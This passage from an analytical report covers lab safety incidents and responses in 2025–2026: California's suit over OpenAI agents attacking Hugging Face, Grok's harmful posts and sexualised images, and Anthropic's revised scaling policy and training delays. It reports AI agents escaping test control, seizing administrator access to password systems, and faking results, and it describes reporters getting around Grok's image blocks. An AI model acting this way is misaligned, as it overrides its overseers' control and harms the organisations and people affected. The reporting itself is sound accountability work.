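California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames OpenAI's pace of development for the attack. On 16 November he sued OpenAI's business and the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the Wall Street Journal story *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) quotes Bonta blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

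Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs in the weeks before the attack. The difference matters for motive, because if staff ignored a warning they understood, someone must have had a reason, possibly a commercial one. OpenAI describes the failure as one of attention or communication, which would mean staff missed the signs. The lawsuit doesn't have to settle which happened, since California can argue that OpenAI endangered the public either way.

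OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the suit as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. In one case, agents gained administrator access to key OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords. Given so many incidents, the warnings in May and June look less like isolated oddities that staff could excusably misread. But the total doesn't show how many of the incidents came before July, how serious they were, or how OpenAI fixed each one.

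California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state may struggle to get those details, though a court could order the company to hand over more.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, and to fine it $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total only $200,000, though it could count violations differently. The demand that OpenAI give up profits matters more, and like the suits over ChatGPT, it could give the company more reason to fix root causes.

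OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. Anthropic has disclosed that its own models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, which partly supports his first point. But that point doesn't answer the complaint about the warnings, because OpenAI's staff saw this message board in May and let the test run in June.

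### The limits of the outside inquiry

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the incident. Two were from METR, which studies the risks of advanced AI models, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days on the work and published a 91-page report. Platformer points out that US law didn't require OpenAI to make this much public. According to METR's statement, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), apart from the redactions the researchers note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

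The inquiry's scope was still narrow. It dealt mostly with 7 to 13 July, which Greenblatt says is the period OpenAI defined as in scope. That period began on the day the tests resumed, after the team noticed the message board in May, the advice on 27 June and the repair on 5 July. The researchers could examine in detail how the agents behaved, but the public still depends almost entirely on OpenAI for information about the human decisions.

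Some readers of the report criticised OpenAI, but not the researchers, for accepting credit for an independent investigation conducted under such restrictive terms. They wanted the kind of access that US investigators get after an air crash, and a law to require it after severe incidents if companies won't agree. A voluntary inquiry also depends on staff feeling free to talk, and OpenAI's staff may feel less free since October, when the company fired three safety researchers. One of them links the firing to communication with METR.

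METR has called for a more thorough response. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The investigators could run the models involved and study their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. OpenAI alone has admitted to more than 80 losses of control in testing, so the public record probably omits many incidents.

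This kind of access would help show whether a lab had fixed the cause of a failure or only blocked one route to it. For example, an outside team could run the repaired model on new impossible tasks and check whether it now stops. Access would be less useful for finding out why the lab chose that repair. For that, investigators would need the responders' messages from 27 June and the discussion about restarting the tests on 7 July, which California's lawyers are better placed than METR to demand.

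## Grok's offensive posts and undressing images

Unlike the escapes by OpenAI's agents, failures by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's lab xAI, happen in public. Grok replies to users on X, the social network xAI has owned since March 2025, so anyone can save its worst posts and time how long they continue. xAI had to explain four failures in eleven months.

| Failure | Cause xAI gave | Fix | Time to the next failure |
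|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: told to ignore sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump | An employee's unauthorised prompt edit | Undid the edit | About 11 weeks |
| May 2025: posts about "white genocide" | An unauthorised prompt edit that bypassed review | Undid the edit, promised stricter review and monitoring | About 8 weeks |
| July 2025: antisemitic posts | A code update that revived old instructions | Removed the old code, reworked the system, published the new prompt | About 25 weeks |
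| December 2025 and January 2026: sexualised images of real people | "Lapses in safeguards" | Limited the feature to subscribers, then blocked some edits | Reporters still obtained such images after the blocks |

### The prompt edits of February and May 2025

In February, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed the edit on an employee who had come from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), he told critics that Musk wasn't involved, that xAI had reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should".

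At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again. For several hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI blamed an unauthorised modification, as it had in February. This time xAI admitted that somebody had got around its review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised new checks on employees who edit the prompt. It also said it would publish its prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team, SpaceDaily reported.

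If xAI's account is right, undoing the edit removed the immediate cause, and the stricter review addressed the root cause, at least in theory. Musk had accused South African leaders of pushing for genocide, so people wondered who had wanted the edit, but no public evidence has settled the question.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

The new checks didn't prevent the next failure, which had a different cause. Late on 7 July, xAI released a code update that gave Grok old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI switched off the chatbot's replies. During those hours, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had promised a monitoring team in May, but either the team wasn't in place or it responded very slowly.

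xAI called this an isolated incident and blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. The old instructions had led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. Musk gave a different diagnosis on 12 July. In a post that Maginative quotes, he said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model, V7, to be much better.

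The head of the lab said publicly that fixing the underlying cause would take better training data, not a prompt edit. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had made much the same point days earlier in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Ringer expected a real repair to need retraining and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids".

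A new foundation model takes months to train, so editing the prompt first was reasonable. The launch of Grok 4 is harder to defend. xAI released it on 9 July, the day after silencing the chatbot, without publishing a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). A lab that believed its training data was at fault could have delayed the launch to test for the problem. xAI kept to the planned date, though no document or witness has tied that decision to investors.

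### How many images Grok made

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account ask Grok to alter a photo of a real person and post the result publicly. From 29 December, huge numbers of users asked it to put women and children in bikinis or remove their clothes.

The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The paper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over eleven days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the nonprofit's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised,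 which scales up to about 3 million. This estimate is higher partly because it also includes images of men and children.

The nonprofit estimated that 23,000 of the images appeared to show children, or one every 41 seconds, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That is about 0.5% of the total, so the estimate must rest on roughly 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction, which puts the low end at about 18,000 images. Judging age from a generated picture adds further uncertainty. Neither count measures how many of the images were made without consent, though victims' complaints leave no doubt that many were.

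### Why a paywall is a different kind of fix

On 9 January 2026 Grok began telling users on X that only paying subscribers could generate or edit images. People who didn't subscribe could still use the feature in Grok's separate app and on its website, Holyrood reported.

Removing a harmful feature stops everyone from using it and costs the lab revenue ($m$ in the earlier formula) for every week it stays off. Limiting the feature to subscribers keeps it available to anyone willing to pay and can bring in revenue, so this narrow fix may make the lab money overall. The paywall also makes later removal more expensive, because some customers will by then be paying partly for the feature. OpenAI had given itself a similar financial reason to keep GPT-4o when it brought the model back for subscribers only.

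Downing Street complained that the paywall merely turned a tool for producing unlawful images into "a premium service", according to Holyrood. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall an attempt to make money from the abuse and found it "pretty leaky". Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* that victims and lawmakers also objected.

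The paywall had some merit as a first mitigation. Subscribers have given X their name and payment details, so the police can trace them more easily, and a small charge deters casual users. A news report carried by LexisNexis (2026) described a noticeable decline in explicit deepfakes that day. The same report noted that Grok's subscriber numbers aren't public, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the paywall earned.

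### Whether the later blocks held

xAI went further on 14 January, when it limited image editing for all Grok users. X said it would block pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app.

After the announcement, nine reporters tried to get around the limits. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) found that Grok still made sexualized images, even when the reporters warned that the person hadn't consented. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok did so for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance in samples this small. The curbs seem to have worked better on Grok's public posts than in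 private chats.

OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused comparable requests, so xAI can't claim that nobody knew how to stop this. Labs can sometimes make that claim when their models flatter people or cheat.

xAI had called the images an "isolated" lapse, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and that xAI fixed the bug at once whenever somebody tricked Grok into doing something unexpected. The Reuters reporters had no need of elaborate tricks, which makes that explanation hard to accept.

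### The dates of xAI's raises

| Date | Grok | xAI's finances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | | $10 billion raise, half of it debt |
| 7 to 9 July 2025 | Antisemitic posts, prompt fix, launch of Grok 4 | |
| 29 December 2025 | Flood of sexualised images begins | |
| 6 January 2026 | | $20 billion raise announced |
| 9 January 2026 | Images on X limited to subscribers | |
| 14 January 2026 | Blocks for all users | |
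| 2 February 2026 | | SpaceX announces that it has bought xAI |
| June 2026 | | SpaceX lists its shares |

The July raise had closed a week before the antisemitic posts, so xAI can't have chosen a quick prompt fix to protect it. The January case fits the claim about capital better. Grok produced sexualised images for eight days while xAI finished a raise, and xAI imposed the first restriction three days after announcing it. That timing is consistent with a lab delaying a costly fix until the money arrived.

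But the investors had presumably agreed most of the terms before the flood of images began, and two bigger deals were still to come when xAI tightened the rules. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) gives the merged company's reported value as $1.25 trillion. If a pending deal discouraged restrictions, xAI would have been less likely to impose the blocks of 14 January when it did. xAI also had a large deal close or pending for much of the year, so some overlap was likely anyway.

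The dates do show that the scandal didn't frighten investors away. xAI had been seeking $15 billion in January and raised $20 billion.

Prosecutors in Paris suspect a much stronger connection. In March 2026, they told the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission that someone may have deliberately stirred up the controversy to inflate the value of X and xAI. They linked this to the listing planned for June, according to News Central TV's *France Probes Musk Over X Deepfake Controversy*. Musk responded by insulting the prosecutors, and later welcomed a report that US officials had refused to help them, according to Fortune (2026).

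The scandal brought users to Grok. Daily downloads of the app rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December, and Musk boasted about its place in the app rankings. The increase could equally have been a side effect that Musk enjoyed, and the prosecutors haven't published evidence of a plan. They think the owners may have used a scandal to attract investors, which is different from the claim that investors' money discourages labs from fixing safety problems properly.

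### What former staff told journalists

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, is the fullest inside account of xAI. Drawing on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, they describe a lab chasing growth. After leaving his government role in May 2025, Musk repeatedly pressed in meetings for a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok.

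The former employees also trace the problem to Grok's training. xAI at first told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when labelling Grok's outputs, so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it, but it had dropped that rule by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator was told it was fine to label AI-made nudes. From the spring onwards, the same person often saw requests to undress somebody, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. On this account, Grok had been complying with such requests for at least seven months before the scandal, so the 25 weeks of apparent calm after July are very weak evidence that it was safe.

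Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. X mostly caught child abuse material by matching it against a database of known pictures, a method that can't detect an image Grok has just made. xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Three senior staff responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving, just as the editing tools reached X.

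Two more former employees spoke to Field at The Verge. One said that "safety is a dead org at xAI", that the company had let the safety team go, and that little review remained beyond basic filters. This is hard to reconcile with the Post's finding that xAI was recruiting for a safety team after the scandal, unless the two accounts describe different months. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that another engineer, Devin Kim, has sued xAI, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders.

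Most of these sources are anonymous, and some may hold a grudge. Still, the Post and The Verge reported similar stories within two weeks of each other, and the Post had documents.

Musk and xAI didn't answer the Post's questions. After The Verge's story, Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and dismissed separate safety departments as fake, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). Some companies spread responsibility this way, but it seems to have worked badly at xAI, since X's safety staff told the Post they struggled to find out which xAI team to contact.

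### Musk's preferences as the explanation

Perhaps money had little to do with it and Musk simply wanted a chatbot with few limits. Field's second source says Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regards safety as censorship. xAI often decided what to release in a company-wide group chat that included him. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who is in a custody dispute with Musk and whose photos Grok users altered, says he often showed her messages asking engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for unapologetically provocative. xAI had marketed Grok as edgy since its launch in 2023, well before either raise in the table.

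Other companies' systems refused the same requests, which supports this view. OpenAI's systems were among them, even though OpenAI was raising more money than xAI and also wanted more users. Pressure to raise capital therefore can't be enough on its own to produce what Grok did. The most obvious difference between the two labs is their leadership.

No public evidence shows an investor asking xAI to add the image feature or remove it. Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI, but Musk runs both companies, so the investment is little evidence of independent approval. Electrek (2026) points out that it exposed everyone who owns a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to xAI. These fund holders have no practical way to object to a chatbot setting.

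A weakness of this explanation is that Musk's tastes and financial interests favored the same choices. He owned a large part of xAI and resented how far Grok trailed ChatGPT in the app rankings. The use of active seconds as a measure also suggests a motive beyond wanting to offend people. The evidence suggests that growth mattered a great deal at xAI and that Musk didn't need pressure from outside investors to pursue it.

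He also set aside his preferences when the law required it. He said Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws of each country or state, and the blocks of 14 January followed that rule closely. The Post found that Americans could still make the banned images in the Grok app after the announcement. Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described limited intervention by the US government at the time. Because the fix applied only where strict laws required it, it looks like a legal compliance measure, and it left the model unchanged.

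### Regulators and what changed

The timing of the fixes fits the regulators' actions better than it fits the capital raises. France accused Grok of producing illegal images on 2 January. RTTNews reported that Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January. The paywall appeared on the day of that deadline. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and xAI announced the wider blocks two days later. Timing alone doesn't prove that either the regulators or the raises caused the fixes, but X itself linked the blocks to what the law forbids.

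Ofcom welcomed the new limits but kept its case open (Reuters, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*, 2026). The European Commission and California's attorney general also opened investigations. On 3 February, police searched X's Paris offices, and Britain's privacy regulator began a separate inquiry into X and xAI. Ofcom said the same day that its powers over standalone chatbots are limited (Figueiredo, 2026). This left a gap in British oversight, because Grok's separate app had been the easiest way around the first restrictions.

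The cases have moved slowly since then. FOX 13 Seattle's *French prosecutors pursue charges against Elon Musk, X over child abuse content* reports that Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, didn't attend voluntary interviews in Paris in April, and that prosecutors said less than three weeks later they were pursuing charges. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, and that X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. That problem wasn't directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom hasn't decided whether X broke the law over the images. If it finds that X did, it could fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

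The Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had filed three annual risk reports under that law, none of which assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". A correct assessment would have forced X to look for the cause before the scandal. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed Grok's safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The article bases the claim about market value on a press report of the Paris prosecutors' suspicion.

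An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the same week. It applies to the capability, so putting it behind a paywall doesn't make it legal. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it hadn't yet enforced its existing ones.

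## Anthropic's changed safety policy and delayed models

xAI restricted Grok's image editing only where the law required it. Anthropic had set itself a stricter standard than the law did. From 2023 it had a written rule that could force it to stop training a model until the safeguards were ready. In February 2026, the month of its $30 billion raise, Anthropic weakened that rule. In November it delayed a model anyway.

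### The rule until February 2026

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of ability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last version under the old system. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. A model that reached this threshold needed filters that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that could stop criminals from stealing its weights. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below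 it.

When the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some responses. If no interim measure was good enough, it had to withdraw a released model, or delete the weights of a model it couldn't secure. It also had to compare each new model during training with the one that had triggered the stronger security rules, and pause training if the new model became as capable before that security was in place. In terms of the earlier formula, Anthropic had promised to pay the cost of delay ($d\,m$) even when a patch looked cheaper.

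The promise had gaps. Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough. If several interim measures met the standard, Anthropic would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. In a footnote, it also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

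### What the revision removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are among its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on what its competitors do. These mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

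| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

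None of these promises requires a delay when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which a lab would feel the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence about its rivals is strong enough.

The revision added some checks. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Reviewers with no financial interest in the company must comment publicly on any heavily redacted report about a highly capable model. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

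Anthropic must also publish safety goals and grade itself on them, though the goals aren't binding. Eight months before its prospectus, Anthropic explained that safety work needs this push because such work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post on the same day, saying the thresholds had turned out to be hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but newer models were available before such trials ended.

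Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and the safeguards for later thresholds might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Under the old policy, a company that needed such security might have had to stop training without knowing when it could resume. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher standards loosely enough to meet them, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

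Its main argument is that if a careful lab stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful lab loses its ability to do safety research. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, then stopping alone lowers the odds.

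That conclusion depends on nobody else stopping. Suppose Anthropic's example had a chance $x$ of persuading the others to stop too, and a general halt raised the odds of a good outcome to 90%. Stopping alone would be better if

$$0.9x + 0.6(1-x) > 0.8,$$

or when $x$ is more than two thirds. Few people would put it that high, but the answer also changes if Anthropic's presence makes the race faster or improves the odds by less than 20 points.

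Several critics doubt that Anthropic's presence helps. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, some of whom argue that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

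Olle Häggström (2026) rejects the bet on moral grounds. He argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

Anthropic doesn't mention investors in its explanation, and a lab with no shareholders could make the same argument about competition. But a company valued at $380 billion would have found it hard to keep a rule that might indefinitely stop its main source of growth. Competition and investor pressure probably both made the old rule less attractive, but the public documents don't show how much each mattered.

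### The February raise and OpenAI's rule

Anthropic announced the $30 billion raise on 12 February and changed the policy 12 days later. Investors therefore agreed to put in the money while the old promise was still in force, which counts against the idea that Anthropic dropped the promise to win their money. Still, a long policy takes time to write, so the drafting probably overlapped with the negotiations, and investors may have known about the change in advance. Anthropic could also have been thinking of the next raise, in May, which was more than twice as large.

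The dates alone are weak evidence. Anthropic lists four further versions between April and July, including one that took effect on 26 May, six days before the company filed privately for its listing. When a company revises its policy this often while raising so much money, some revisions will fall close to fundraising events by chance. The footnote about rivals was in the policy by May 2025, at least nine months before the revision, so Anthropic had been considering this kind of exception for some time.

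OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025, about two weeks after announcing its $40 billion raise. It revised its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, to say that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

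OpenAI's rule keeps the safeguards in place until a rival releases something dangerous. Anthropic's new policy is looser in this respect, because its promises to delay apply only if it is well ahead or its rivals are already careful. But OpenAI's exception could let one reckless company lower the standard for everyone. Both labs changed their rules soon after raising capital but gave competition as the reason, and the timing doesn't show whether fundraising or competition led to the changes.

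### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April, less than two months after the revision, Anthropic decided not to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Amodei returned to the model's cyber risks in a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

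This is better evidence against the claim about capital than anything Anthropic did in November. The model was finished and customers wanted it, but Anthropic accepted a limit on sales when investors were about to value its shares. It closed its next raise about a month later.

However, nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it gave up. The selected organisations could still become paying customers, and a restricted release uses less computing power, which labs are often short of. Saying a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises its abilities to investors.

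Restricting access was also a first mitigation, which protected the public but left the model just as capable of hacking. A general release would need safeguards that could stop misuse by millions of people.

### The measures of 30 November

Amodei announced several delays and safety measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. There were two main delays, which some headlines treated as one. One was a six-week delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted this.

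Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying this pushed back some launches. The pause has no fixed length. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

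For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. He is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models faster than people can check them.

According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These moves might do more to fix root causes than the delay, because six weeks is near the short end of the time needed to change reward signals or data, while the reassigned staff can keep working after training starts.

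Better filters are a less thorough fix, because the model can still do what they block. In September, while it was seeking investors, Anthropic promised customers that its filters would interrupt them far less often. By late November, it had decided that its filters weren't good enough for more capable models. The pause may simply be a response to stronger models, but the public record would look much the same if a lab had loosened its filters before a share sale and tightened them afterwards.

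### How much time the delays buy

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group based this estimate on a model of how AI research speeds up, and thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic continues its other research during the delay and can use what it learns when training starts.

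The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic repeats it for every advance. Lifland expects that repeating it throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimated delays are all medians of very wide ranges.

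In a simpler calculation, Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, and that all progress halts during each 14-day wait. The total delay would then be 84 days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate, and complains that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei defending the six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because Anthropic could lose much of its lead over OpenAI in six weeks while barely changing when the world gets dangerous AI. Anthropic's loss matters more for the question about capital. Lifland's two to three days is a poor measure of that loss, and it doesn't show whether the delay will produce a better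 repair.

That cost is hard to estimate. It would be highest if the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's growth by six weeks. At the third quarter's growth rate of 45%, revenue would then be about 16% lower, or $2.6 billion on that quarter's sales. The real figure is probably much lower, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models. It could even be close to zero if Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, raised this possibility.

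Jacob Young replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic could answer the question itself by saying when it had planned to start training and what it used the computing power for instead. OpenAI had slowed its own training after the Hugging Face breach, so a delay in November may have set Anthropic back less against its rivals than it would have a year earlier.

### Caution after the money had arrived

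Anthropic announced the delay after it had already raised $81 billion on the stock exchange (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors who bought at the listing price did not know about the delay. The worked example would predict this timing for a lab that puts off an expensive fix until a raise has closed.

It would also happen if the training run was due in late November by coincidence. Amodei didn't say when Anthropic made the decision. If Anthropic decided before the shares went on sale, it chose caution while a raise was pending and announced the decision later. Either way, the delay isn't the strongest kind of evidence against the claim, because Anthropic didn't risk the offering price by announcing it.

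Investors seem to have liked the news, or at least not minded it. Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the shares had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before and were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading. That gain added roughly $130 billion to the company's value, about 50 times the high estimate of the revenue lost to the delay in a quarter.

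The delay may not have caused the rise. Investors may have been buying because of weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, and newly listed shares move a lot from day to day. But the rise doesn't support the fear that investors would punish a six-week delay.

Caution may even benefit Anthropic commercially. Amodei writes in the November essay that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, that rivals then become more interested in copying it, and that customers sometimes behave similarly. He calls this the "Race to the Top". If he's right, Anthropic's caution is less self-sacrificing than it seems. It would also weaken the claim about capital, since investors in a company that profits from its reputation for safety have a reason to want deep fixes. The benefit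 is probably largest for measures the public can see, and a change to reward signals is much less visible than a pause.

Politics could also explain the timing. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, and voters angry about AI had helped shape the midterm elections, as Johnson notes. The new Congress meets in January, when the delay is due to end, and a company asking lawmakers to regulate the industry is more persuasive if it has already slowed down.

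Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) thinks that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing, and that circumstances outsiders can't see have sometimes forced its choices.

### Amodei's statements and what followed

Amodei spoke about commercial pressure or slowing down several times in 2026. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", could make AI's risks worse. He said Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit", but that labs now had to improve their models more slowly.

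| Date | Amodei's statement | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| February | The company was under great commercial pressure and wanted to keep its tenfold growth going | Weakened its promise to pause that month, and more than tripled run-rate revenue by May |
| September | Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of employees | Had evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture inside the company by November |
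| September | Labs must slow the pace of progress | Delayed one training run and adopted the 14-day wait |
| November | Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission | Restricted Mythos and paused new releases, but gave no figure for the cost |
| November | The law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days | Adopted 14 days for itself |

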